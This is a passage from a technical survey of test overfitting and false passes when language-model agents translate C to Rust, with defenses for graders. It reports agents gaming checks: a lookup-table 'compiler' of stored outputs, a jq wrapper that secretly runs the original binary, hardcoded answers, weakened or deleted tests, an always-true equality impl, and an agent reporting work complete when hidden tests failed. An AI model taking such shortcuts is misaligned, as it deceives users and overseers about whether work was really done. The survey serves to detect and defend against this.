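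Patches overfit more when the repair tool had only a subset of the tests. When the starting program already passed most tests, the tools were at least as likely to break working behavior as to fix anything. This is also a concern for translation, because a late repair usually changes a program that is mostly right.

The students overfit about as much as the tools did. They never saw the instructor's tests, only how many each submission passed. So a score and the chance to resubmit may be enough to cause overfitting in people trying to solve the problem.

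GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in larger programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct patches for two of the defects. Some of the acceptance tests checked only that the program exited normally, not what it printed. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on every test, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Removing a feature stops it from failing, and the tests rarely covered what was lost.

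Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches. One explanation they offer is that GenProg's edits could not produce a correct fix for most of these defects. In the notation above, `q` was close to zero, so nearly every patch that passed the tests had to be wrong, and better tests could only turn false passes into failures. Language models write correct code far more often, so GenProg's error rates do not apply to them.

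### Repairing against a generated test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment with language models. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each with hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct. For each of 449 SWE-bench tasks, a model wrote a fix, and a separate tool using the same model wrote a test from the bug report.

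With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the initial fixes passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The other 220 fixes went into a repair loop of up to 15 rounds, which gave the model the generated test and the error logs and let it revise either the code or the test. The loop produced 22 new passes, of which 14 failed the hidden tests. One of the remaining eight had already been correct before the loop, and the loop broke two other fixes that had been correct, so the net gain was five correct fixes.

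Over all the accepted fixes, the share of false passes rose from 21.8% to 25.5%. With GPT-4o it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

One of the Django tasks shows how such a false pass happens. The web framework displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked one simple value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. After the first fix failed, the model wrote a version that converts the value to JSON and, if the conversion fails, shows the placeholder for an empty field. This version passes the generated test but fails the hidden tests, which include a value that JSON cannot represent and require the page to display it unchanged.

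Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by hiding the test from the model. In one variant, they still gave the model debugging hints, such as the line where the failure occurred. In another, they told it only that its fix had not passed.

| What the model saw | Claude: new passes | Of these, false | GPT-4o: new passes | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
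| Hints only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Neither | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Hiding the test reduced the number of passes, including some correct ones, but did not clearly reduce the share that were false. The groups are too small to rank the variants. More than half of the new passes were false even with the test hidden, though the model then had little opportunity to write code for the test's exact contents. Selection would produce that result, since the model had up to 15 tries and the loop stopped at the first pass.

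These rates are probably higher than a C-to-Rust loop would show. The 220 tasks were harder than average because the model had already failed them, and the experiment did not compare repair with drawing fresh attempts. The generated tests could also be wrong, because a model had to guess the right behavior from a bug report, whereas a translation loop can run the C to find it. Better tests helped. When Ahmed and colleagues let the loop use the hidden tests, only 5.8% of Claude's passing fixes and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke existing behavior.

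### What feedback improved in C-to-Rust translation

Weiss and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of a repair loop for C-to-Rust translation. They ran every file 20 times and found that most of the improvement came from the first round of feedback.

Feedback also narrowed the differences between models. Without it, GPT-4o mini's success rate on a single run was about 50% higher than that of Phi-4, a small open model. With up to five versions per run, the advantage shrank to 13%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, did better on the first attempt but followed the same curve. Most files over 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) still failed, while those under 500 almost always succeeded.

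Part of the gain is real, because feedback also fixed compiler errors. The design also limits patching for individual counterexamples, because each revised translation must pass another fuzzing run, which may find others.

It does much less about selection. A file counts as a success if any of five runs passes, and each run can produce five versions, so up to 25 versions may be tested. If a wrong version had only a 1% chance of surviving the fuzzer, at least one of 25 independent wrong versions would pass 22% of the time. Weiss and colleagues also rewrote the C in ways that preserve its behavior, such as renaming variables or swapping `for` loops for `while` loops. Translating 20 such variants and keeping the best result for each file raised the success rate by up to 9%. They consider this variety useful because an automated check can pick out the versions that work. That is true if the check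 is reliable, but the same process also selects wrong versions that the fuzzer misses.

Weiss and colleagues did not run the accepted translations on held-out inputs, so their figures show how feedback affects passing but not how many of the passes were false. The functions were small, and the fuzzer may have missed very little.

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that early repairs bring real improvements. They ran several repair tools for up to ten rounds each, on tasks that included generating code, writing tests and translating between programming languages. In every case, most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds. They scored each round of the translation tool on a full held-out test suite, and its success rate rose by an average of 32% after the first repair, 1.5% after the second, and progressively less after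 that. Later rounds therefore add few correct programs, and the programs still being repaired by then are the hard cases, where a pass is least trustworthy.

### How the gap grows in larger programs

Most of these experiments use short programs or small changes. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built whole systems from written specifications. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. None of the tasks is a translation, so the agents had no original program to run or to copy the structure from, and the sizes of the gaps are not estimates for C-to-Rust translation.

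Zhao and colleagues measure the generalization gap between two test suites. Each task has visible tests that check one feature at a time and held-out tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, and a reference solution passes both suites.

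Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests differed widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the system organized its attempts. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps between the two, but even the strongest models had some gap.

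The gap was larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, the fit has an R² of 0.21, so size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

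Sparser testing may account for part of the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one test per 96 lines, while the long ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of program size from that of sparser tests. The same combination is likely in translation, where a large C library may come with only a modest test suite.

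Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap. It stayed above zero throughout, and the typical gap grew late in the run under two of the three search strategies. In one run, the search discarded a genuine but incomplete C compiler in favor of a lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, found a steeper trend when agents tried to speed up GPU code. The difference between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved in realistic use grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Those tasks measured speed instead of correctness, but the loop had the same structure.

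Zhao and colleagues tried to make the visible tests more like the held-out ones by adding tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no signal to do it, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right. In the compiler's case, they think the extra tests placed conflicting demands on closely connected parts of the code.

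### Whether the gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which usually means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. They treat any positive gap as evidence that an agent gamed the visible tests, but their own inspection of the programs doesn't support such a broad use of the term. They report that "deliberate exploits are rare" and that most failures come from missed edge cases or from features that work separately but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and they say this was "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

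Overfitting is a better name for what the gap measures, though even that may imply too much about the cause. The held-out tests are harder than the visible ones because each requires several features to work together, so an agent that wrote its program from the specification and never ran a test could also show a gap. Claude's C Compiler, which nobody tuned on SpecBench, has a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepts invalid programs. SpecBench doesn't include agents that build the same systems without access to the visible tests, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from repeated repair.

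## Special-casing tested inputs and calling the original C

Most of the gaps in SpecBench came from incomplete or faulty programs. A few came from programs that passed the visible tests without doing the task. The clearest example was a program meant to be a C compiler that could not compile C code. In C-to-Rust work, a translator can similarly pass the tests by storing the answers to the visible ones (special-casing) or by having the Rust run the original C (delegation). Testing on new inputs exposes special-casing but not delegation, so the two shortcuts need different defenses.

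### A compiler made of stored answers

SpecBench's compiler task has 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones. In one run, Zhao and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had run the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler on the same machine, and saved the resulting outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it wrote hashes the source code it receives, looks up the hash in the table, and produces a program that prints the stored output.

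The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search chose it over a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Ranking by the held-out score would have kept the compiler, but the held-out tests would then have guided the search.

A translator could easily build such a table, because the original C gives the right answer for any input, as GCC did here. In Rust, the table might be a `match` on whole inputs, like the lookup table for `clamp_digit`. The check passes because it tries only inputs in the table, but almost any other input would expose the special-casing.

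Special cases are harder to find when they sit in front of code that mostly works. For example, the one-line repair of `clamp_digit` from earlier returns 7 for `" 7"` and leaves every other string to Rust's parser. A new test with `"5"` passes because the parser handles it correctly, but one with `" 8"` fails because the parser rejects the leading space. New inputs that resemble the visible ones are therefore a good way to look for special cases. A reader may also notice them, since nothing in the C treats `" 7"` differently from `" 8"`.

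### How often agents special-case

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setting where cheating was easy. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a test script and a file of tests with their expected outputs. When a test failed, the script printed the input, the agent's output and the expected output, much as a repair loop reports a counterexample. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents.

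They separated hardcoded answers from what they call heuristic solutions, which handle many of the tests in a structured way but don't solve the problem. One such solution might work out small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider this less blatant than hardcoding, though in a translation both would be wrong. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the three commercial agents produced:

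| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, Codex hardcoded answers for four problems, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the increase makes sense because a correct solution to some of them could not pass. A C-to-Rust translator faces the same problem when a test expects behavior that differs from the C program's, as some CRUST-Bench tests did. Wrong expected outputs may therefore encourage special-casing in translation too.

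Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in a common setup, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They found no significant trend in cheating over time across all the models, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the decline may not carry over to harder tasks. Models cheat less on problems they can solve, so a stronger model may cheat less on a fixed benchmark and still cheat on tasks at the edge of its ability.

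Other measured rates are similar. Anthropic tested its own models on coding tasks chosen to elicit cheating. Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered a classifier 14% of the time, while both rates were 1% for Sonnet 4.5. METR, an independent evaluator, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%). All three models date from 2025, and the figures cover more than special-casing, so they are at best a rough guide to current models' behavior in a translation loop.

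### Held-out tests, model judges and file checks

EvilGenie also compares three ways of detecting these shortcuts, including held-out tests. On the problems with sound tests, nine solutions from the commercial agents passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Two had hardcoded answers and three were heuristic. The other four were honest attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly, and each failed only one held-out test. Failing a held-out test is therefore weak evidence that a program special-cases the tested inputs, although it is good evidence that the program is wrong.

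The held-out tests caught every hardcoded solution that had passed the visible tests, but they did less well with heuristic solutions. Of the six heuristic solutions from Claude Code that passed the visible tests, three also passed the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to the poor range of the original tests, from which they drew the held-out tests at random. If a suite contains few large inputs with a nonzero answer, a random sample of it will also contain few.

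Language models did better as judges, deciding from the problem and the finished code whether the code was a legitimate attempt. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known case, and two older models made no errors. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases. The researchers reviewed flagged solutions but only spot-checked the others, so a shortcut that every method missed would not be counted as a judge's error.

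Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges in another study did substantially worse on code from SWE-bench's larger projects. A translated library would be similarly hard to judge, although a judge of translations can compare the Rust with the original C and look for branches that have no counterpart there.

The third method checks for edits to the test files. It mainly flagged Gemini CLI for deleting the test script after a correct solution had passed. It can't detect special-casing, because the special cases are in the solution and the test files don't change.

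It makes sense for a translation loop to run held-out inputs first, because this takes little compute and also catches ordinary errors. A judge can then read the translations that pass. Some agents in EvilGenie hardcoded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. A team deciding which translations to accept can ignore those failures, but researchers studying agent behavior would miss such cases if they looked only at passing programs.

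### A translation of jq that ran the original

An agent doesn't need to store the original program's outputs if it can run the original program. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on translating whole projects from one programming language to another. The finished benchmark has 21 projects and 11,616 tests, which the agents never see. The tests use each program through its command line or web interface, so the same tests work in any language.

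In a preliminary experiment with ten projects, Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests but translated only three of the projects. For five, it wrote wrappers that ran the original program, and for the other two it used external libraries or copied in existing projects. Claude Code tried to translate nine and used an external library for the tenth. Its scores were lower because its translations had bugs.

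Codex wrote one of its wrappers instead of translating jq, a C program that processes JSON data, into Go. According to its log, the agent first judged that reproducing every jq option was unrealistic. It considered running the existing binary, noted that this "feels like cheating", and then decided that users might accept it given the time constraints. The Go program it wrote finds the C binary in the neighboring source folder and runs it with the same arguments.

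The Rust equivalent takes only a few lines:

```rust
use std::process::{exit, Command};

fn main() {
    let status = Command::new("../src/jq")
        .args(std::env::args_os().skip(1))
        .status()
        .unwrap();
    exit(status.code().unwrap_or(1));
}
```

Unlike the `clamp_digit` wrapper, this one contains no `unsafe` code. Starting another program is a safe operation in Rust, so requiring the translation to be entirely safe Rust would not exclude it. All the C code's memory errors remain, in a separate process.

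### Why new inputs don't expose delegation

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from storing their answers, but it did not stop these wrappers. Because a wrapper calls the original C, the harness compares the C with itself, whether the input is visible, held out or fuzzed. A test can still expose a mistake in the wrapper, such as a dropped argument, but the agent can fix the mistake and keep the wrapper.

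Stronger testing can even make wrappers a larger share of what the loop accepts. Let `w` be the chance that an attempt is a working wrapper. With `q` still the chance of a correct translation and `f` now the chance that any other attempt passes, the earlier formula becomes:

```
Share of accepted programs that are correct translations
    = q / (q + w + f(1 − q − w))
```

More tests reduce `f` but leave `w` unchanged. Suppose that 5% of attempts are wrappers and the tests reject every faulty translation, so `f` is zero. If 30% of attempts are correct translations, they make up 86% of the accepted programs. If the program is so hard that only 1% of attempts are correct, correct translations make up only 17%.

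In practice `w` probably rises as `q` falls, since the size of the task is given in the jq log as a reason for the wrapper. Two of Codex's three genuine translations were of the smallest projects in the benchmark, with 14 and 762 lines. The third was of JMESPath, a query language project with about 19,300 lines, so size was not the only influence.

### Telling the agent not to

In the preliminary experiment, Li, Ahmed and colleagues prompted the agent for identical behavior and did not mention wrappers. They then revised the prompt to ban running the source program, calling it through a foreign function interface, and using external libraries for the core of the work. They warned the agent that violations would be detected and would score zero, and told it that a partial but genuine translation was worth more than a wrapper that passed every test.

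Li, Ahmed and colleagues report that this eliminated the shortcuts, but they do not describe how they checked. The scores support this claim for the harder projects. With the new prompt, Codex CLI passed only 4.7% of the jq tests and averaged 30.4% over the full benchmark, whereas a working wrapper would have passed nearly everything. The scores are less informative where Codex did well. For example, it passed every test for a parser for TOML files, but it could have done so with either a good translation or an existing library.

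Evidence from a similar task shows that telling agents not to cheat does not always stop them. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild a program from only its compiled binary and documentation. In one experiment, the agents had open internet access and were told not to cheat. A panel of nine model judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agents had looked up the original source code. The benchmark blocks internet access by default because the agents cheated often and the judges were unreliable.

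In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran four models on ProgramBench tasks. They explicitly forbade the agents to copy the original program or its source, use the internet, or submit anything that wrapped or derived from the original. They found 96 runs over four tasks that broke these rules. In some, the program started the original binary at run time, while in others the build included a precompiled copy of it or compiled the project's real source code. They don't report how many runs this was out of, so we can't tell how often agents break such rules.

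One possible explanation is that the agents lost access to the rules during long runs. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to handle, the agent replaces it with a summary. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Forgetting doesn't explain the wrappers. In the two tasks that Salle and colleagues analyzed most closely, agents built the wrappers before the first summary, while they still had the full instructions. Opus 4.6 broke a rule before its first summary in 10 of its 12 violating runs, typically within about the first 30 of roughly 1,400 steps.

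After a summary, agents broke 0.6% of the rules it had omitted and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 of these violations involved the internet. Repeating the rules in every summary would be an easy precaution, but it would not have prevented the wrappers.

### Removing the C before grading

Withholding the original program from the translator is rarely practical, because the repair loop needs it as the oracle. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which also uses ProgramBench, gives its agents a second copy of the original binary to compare outputs against as they work. Its prompt forbids wrapping the binary or passing work to it, but the binary is still available to call.

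A grader can test the finished program without the original C by copying only the Rust source to a clean machine with no network access and none of the project's C source, binaries or compiled libraries. It then builds the Rust there and compares its outputs with ones the C produced earlier on another machine. A Rust program that calls the project's C functions will fail to link, and one that starts the C binary will fail when it runs. Codex's jq wrapper depended on a binary in the source folder, so it would have failed every test that expected output from jq.

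This test applies to the finished translation. Systems such as SACTOR deliberately mix Rust and C during translation, but the final version should work without the C.

Grading without the original C can still miss translations that call it, because a translator may copy C files into the Rust project or add a Rust package that contains the same C library. Such packages are common and useful. By convention, the names of packages that link to a C library end in `-sys`, and some include the C source and compile it during the build. A translation of a compression library that depended on one of these could build on a clean machine and still run the old C. The grader should check the project's files and all its dependencies, including indirect ones.

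Inspecting the compiled program can also reveal calls to C, because standard tools can list the names, or symbols, of the foreign functions it links to. Nearly all Rust programs use some C functions from the operating system's libraries, so the grader should look for names that belong to the original project. Another tool can record each process that the program starts. Some programs, such as shells, have good reason to start others, so the grader should compare this list with the processes that the C version starts.

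The compiler can enforce part of a ban on calling the original C. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a Rust package makes the compiler reject `unsafe` code in that package, including calls to ordinary foreign functions. It does not apply to dependencies or stop the program from starting another program. It is also too strict for some translations, such as drop-in replacements for C libraries, which need some unsafe code where existing C programs call into them. Such a project could confine `unsafe` to a thin outer layer and review that layer by hand.

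| Defense | Rust calls the original C function | Rust starts the original binary | A dependency contains the C library |
|---|---|---|---|
| More test inputs | no | no | no |
| Grading without the original C | yes | yes | no |
| Forbidding `unsafe` code | yes | no | no |
| Listing linked symbols | yes | no | usually |
| Recording started processes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewing dependencies | no | no | yes |

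Salle and colleagues automated some of this inspection. Their scripts search each submission for calls that start other programs, copied source folders, the original project's copyright notice and file names, and precompiled binaries. They also search the agent's commands for internet access. The searches are deliberately broad so that they miss little, which produces many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 then reads the matches alongside the task's rules and reports a violation only if it can point to concrete evidence, such as a file or a command. It also counts attempts that did not improve the score, such as a broken wrapper.

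### How common the shortcuts are in C-to-Rust work

There are few direct reports of either shortcut in C-to-Rust translation. The stored-answer compiler came from a task with no program to translate, the jq wrapper was in Go, and ProgramBench's agents had a binary but no source code. RepoMod-Bench includes one C-to-Rust project, the calculator bc. Wrappers were forbidden, and three of the four agents passed none of bc's tests while the fourth passed 25.8%, so none could have submitted a working wrapper.

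The available evidence from C-to-Rust systems mostly points to mistakes rather than cheating. ACToR's developers reviewed their final translations and found no constructs meant to bypass the checks. Most of the false passes that Hassnain describes look like ordinary bugs. Hassnain's results are some evidence against special-casing, because the new inputs would have exposed a table of stored answers. They are much weaker evidence against delegation, because a Rust program that called the original C could have agreed with it throughout the re-test.

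The shortcuts a model can take also depend on its access. Many older systems send a model one function at a time and receive Rust code in return. The model can write special cases for any inputs the loop reports, but it can't search a folder for a binary to run. Newer systems such as ACToR and ACTOR use agents that can run commands and work on whole programs, as the agents in RepoMod-Bench did. Rates from the older systems may therefore understate the risk of delegation in the newer ones.

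## Checks that are weakened or compare nothing

Special-casing and delegation can get past a check that works as intended, but a wrong translation can also pass because the check is faulty. To catch a difference between the C and Rust programs, the harness must run an input that exposes it, collect the output that shows it, treat the two outputs as different, and report a failure to the repair loop. A fault at any step turns a mismatch into a pass. Hassnain found such faults in the released pipelines of several C-to-Rust systems, and other researchers have recorded coding agents weakening tests.

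### How a harness loses a mismatch

This short Python harness looks reasonable but has a fault at almost every step:

```python
for data in load_inputs("corpus/"):
    if not meets_preconditions(data):
        continue
    try:
        c = run("./original", data, timeout=5)
        rust = run("./translation", data, timeout=5)
    except Timeout:
        continue
    if normalize(c.stdout) != normalize(rust.stdout):
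        print("MISMATCH", data)
```

If the `corpus` folder is empty, the loop never runs. The harness skips any input on which the Rust code hangs, and it also skips valid inputs if the precondition test is too strict. It compares only the printed output, so it misses a wrong exit code or a damaged file, and `normalize` may erase real differences in that output. The script prints mismatches but still exits with code 0, which by convention means success, so a repair loop that reads only the exit code will record a pass every time. Faults like these are easy to overlook because correct translations still pass.

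### Inputs that never reach the comparison

VERT, a system by Yang and colleagues, compares each translation with a second Rust version of the program, which it produces mechanically from the C. Its fuzzing tool can either generate new inputs or replay a saved collection. The released command only replays, and Hassnain found that just 2 of the 506 benchmark programs come with a saved collection, so the command has no inputs to replay for the other 504.

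Hassnain fuzzed 36 defective VERT functions for 30 seconds each, and the fuzzer reported failures in 24. Only six of those 24 had a failure that was a real difference on an input for which the C is well-defined, so turning on input generation would not have been enough without a screen for undefined behavior.

VERT's model checker had a different fault, which let translations pass without being compared with the C. Its harness ends with an assertion that the two results are equal, and the model checker searches for an execution that violates it. The harness ran the translation on the fixed value 12 and the copy of the C on an unknown value that could be only 0 or 1. No execution reached the assertion, so the model checker found no violation and reported success. This happened in all 90 bounded model-checking passes in VERT's records, including 21 for defective translations.

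The hexagonal-number function shows why nobody noticed that the model checker never reached the assertion. A correct translation returns 276 for 12, while the C code returns 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. If the model checker had reached the assertion, it would presumably have rejected even correct translations, and the developers would have investigated. A quick test for this fault is to replace the assertion with one that is always false. If the check still passes, no execution reaches that line.

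Preconditions are harder to get right, because a harness should skip some inputs. A function may require that the lower end of a range not exceed the upper end, so its behavior on a reversed range is little evidence about the translation. FLOURINE's fuzzer counts differences on reversed ranges, while Hassnain excluded them. Hassnain also tested VERT's integer functions only on values from 0 to 512, which excluded the negative and larger numbers on which six functions differ from the C. Those six are wrong in practice only if their callers pass such numbers. A harness should therefore record how many inputs each filter removed and how many it compared, and it should fail if it compared none.

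### Outputs that the harness ignores or repairs

C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, loses the last part of its input when it reads from a pipe. It drops 4,095 bytes of the file used in one of the system's own acceptance tests. The test passes anyway because it compares only the exit status and the error message, not the output. It sends the output to `/dev/full`, a special Linux file where every write fails as if the disk were full, which is a sensible way to test whether a program reports write errors.

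Libraries can also produce results by calling a function that the user supplies. The C library libcsv calls one for each field it reads. With one option set, it passes a null pointer for the empty field in `a,,b` and an empty string for the one in `a,"",b`. In RustAssure's translation, the two are indistinguishable. RustAssure's check of individual functions replaces such calls with stubs, so it can't compare what the user's function receives. RustAssure's records contain no verdict for the libcsv function that makes these calls, so the example shows a gap in the check but not a confirmed false pass.

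RustMap's check repaired the output before comparing it. The system translated the compression program bzip2, and every compressed file that the Rust version writes begins with 5,000 zero bytes. The standard `bzip2 -d` command rejects these files, so decompressing them directly would have exposed the error. Instead, the check first ran them through `bzip2recover`, a tool that salvages data from damaged archives, and then decompressed the result with the original C program. This recovered the test files intact, so the check passed.

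A harness often needs to normalize outputs, removing differences that don't matter, before comparing them. The released check for RustMap's other programs compares whole logs without normalizing them and finds differences for every program, so it can't separate good translations from bad ones. When Hassnain ignored differences in spacing, capitalization and floating-point precision, 13 of the programs still gave wrong results. One reads the Roman numeral `MCmxC` as 1000.

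Each of these rules can also hide an error. Ignoring capitalization would be wrong for a program that converts text to capitals. Numerical tolerances can hide errors in small values. For four systems, Hassnain accepted results that differed by up to one part in a million, or by up to 0.000001 for results smaller than 1. By that rule 0.0000001 and 0.0000009 match, although one is nine times the other. This may not matter for a percentage, but it could for a probability or a physical constant.

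### Timeouts, skipped tests and exit codes

When only the Rust program times out, the harness should report a failure, or at least a separate result, because dropping the input would hide infinite loops. Slow computers cause some timeouts, so the harness can retry with a longer limit first.

Skipping tests can also be reasonable. C2SaferRust keeps a rewrite only if every test script that passed on the rule-based starting version still passes. This isolates the effect of the rewrite, but it permanently excludes any script that failed at the start. RustMap's test run never reached two of its programs, though its paper reports that all 125 produce the same output as the C versions. Comparing the number of tests planned with the number completed would reveal this gap. In His2Trans, the tests that missed the faulty function in `buffer` had replaced the project's own tests.

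SACTOR's own test detects the always-true stub in the poker program and prints a failure message, but exits with code 0. SACTOR's check reads only the exit code, so it accepted the translation.

Hassnain found these faults in released pipelines, but the findings do not show that any translator caused them. The faults look like ordinary engineering mistakes, and they would let through wrong code from a careful human programmer as readily as from a model. They are more harmful in a repair loop, however. If a check can't detect an error, a version with only that error is certain to pass, and the loop will stop there.

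### How often agents weaken tests

A coding agent with permission to edit the tests can introduce the same faults. It is hard to measure how often this happens because most edits to tests are legitimate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports that four coding agents changed test files in 445 of 504 steps because their tasks required it. Counting edited files would have flagged most of their steps.

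*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition of cheating in its study of a small coding agent trained at Microsoft. A pattern search flagged 21.3% of the agent's runs for suspicious actions, such as editing test files or looking through the project's past commits. Three language models then judged each flagged run, and a majority of them found an attempt to cheat in 2.5% of all runs. Most of these attempts weakened a test that would grade the agent's work.

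Rates were higher in the training runs examined in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). An automated review found that the agent tampered with the tests' expected behavior in 3.7% of runs and with the code that runs the evaluation in 8.3%. These runs passed less often than average (47% and 41%, compared with 60%), perhaps because the environment prevented tampering from helping or because the agent tampered mainly when it was already stuck.

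In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) deliberately chose conditions that encourage cheating. Eight models attempted nine EvilGenie problems whose tests were known to be faulty. A run counted as hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed the test files, even if its solution was correct.

| Study | Setting | What counted | Share of runs |
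|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | 145 problems with sound tests | Changing the test files, apart from deleting them | 0.7% for Gemini CLI, 0% for Codex and Claude Code |
| Kim and colleagues (FrogNano) | Repairs to real software projects | Confirmed attempts to cheat, mostly weakened tests | 2.5% |
| Qwen Team | Training on software repairs | Tampering with expected behavior | 3.7% |
| Qwen Team | Training on software repairs | Tampering with the evaluation code | 8.3% |
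| Gomez | Nine problems with faulty tests | Any change to the test files | 9.7% |

The settings and definitions differ too much for the table to rank models, but agents seem to change tests more often when the tests are wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the task's description, so an agent could pass only by violating the description. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks, based on SWE-bench. Editing the tests, which the instructions forbade, accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. The models date from 2025, but a translator faces a similar situation when its tests expect something the C doesn't do.

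One method in that study changes the comparison without touching a test file. The agent returns an object that claims to equal anything. A Rust version would look like this:

```rust
impl PartialEq for Output {
    fn eq(&self, _other: &Self) -> bool {
        true
    }
}
```

Rust's `assert_eq!` uses this definition, so it would pass for any two values of type `Output`. The code is safe Rust and is part of the translation, which the translator is allowed to write. A harness can avoid the problem by converting results to plain numbers or bytes and comparing those.

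Evidence from ordinary software development is more reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted). Changes made with agents had 24–30% lower odds of modifying tests and 23–49% lower odds of deleting them than human-written changes of the same size. But the data excludes rejected changes, and reviewers may have rejected some that removed useful tests. The counts also don't show whether an edit weakened a test.

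A new test can be weak from the start. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock replaces a real component and returns a preset answer. Mocks are often useful, but a test that replaces too much may run little of the program. RustAssure's stubs similarly hid what libcsv passed to its caller.

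None of these studies involved C-to-Rust translation, so nobody knows how often translators weaken their own checks.

### When the translator writes the tests

A translator that can edit the tests may weaken them during a repair loop, because the loop ends when the tests pass and changing an expected value may be easier than fixing the Rust. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) describes a system that translates a project's C tests into Rust along with the program. When a translated test fails, the system instructs a repair agent to fix "test code or production code as appropriate" until the test passes.

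This permission is reasonable because a model also translated the tests, so the test may be wrong. But the same agent decides whether the code or the test is wrong and has to make the test pass.

A misunderstanding shared by a program and its tests can have the same effect without any attempt to cheat. Dhuri gave agents a page of general rules. One rule called for idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request. Another told the agents to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for the keys. OpenAI's Codex CLI added them anyway and wrote tests that passed. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete although its program failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. The 11 steps come from only four projects, and three other agents with the same rules followed the task.

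A model that wrote the parser version of `clamp_digit` might also write a test that expects 0 for `" 7"`. Getting the expected value by running the C code prevents this.

Some tests still need to be changed. A program may print the time, a temporary file name or its own path, all of which vary between runs. A test may rely on undefined behavior, or expect a value that the C program never produces. If the harness forbids every change, these problems remain, so someone other than the translator needs to be able to fix them. In Gomez's experiment, 70 of the 95 runs that changed a test file also submitted a correct solution.

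### Keeping the check out of the translator's reach

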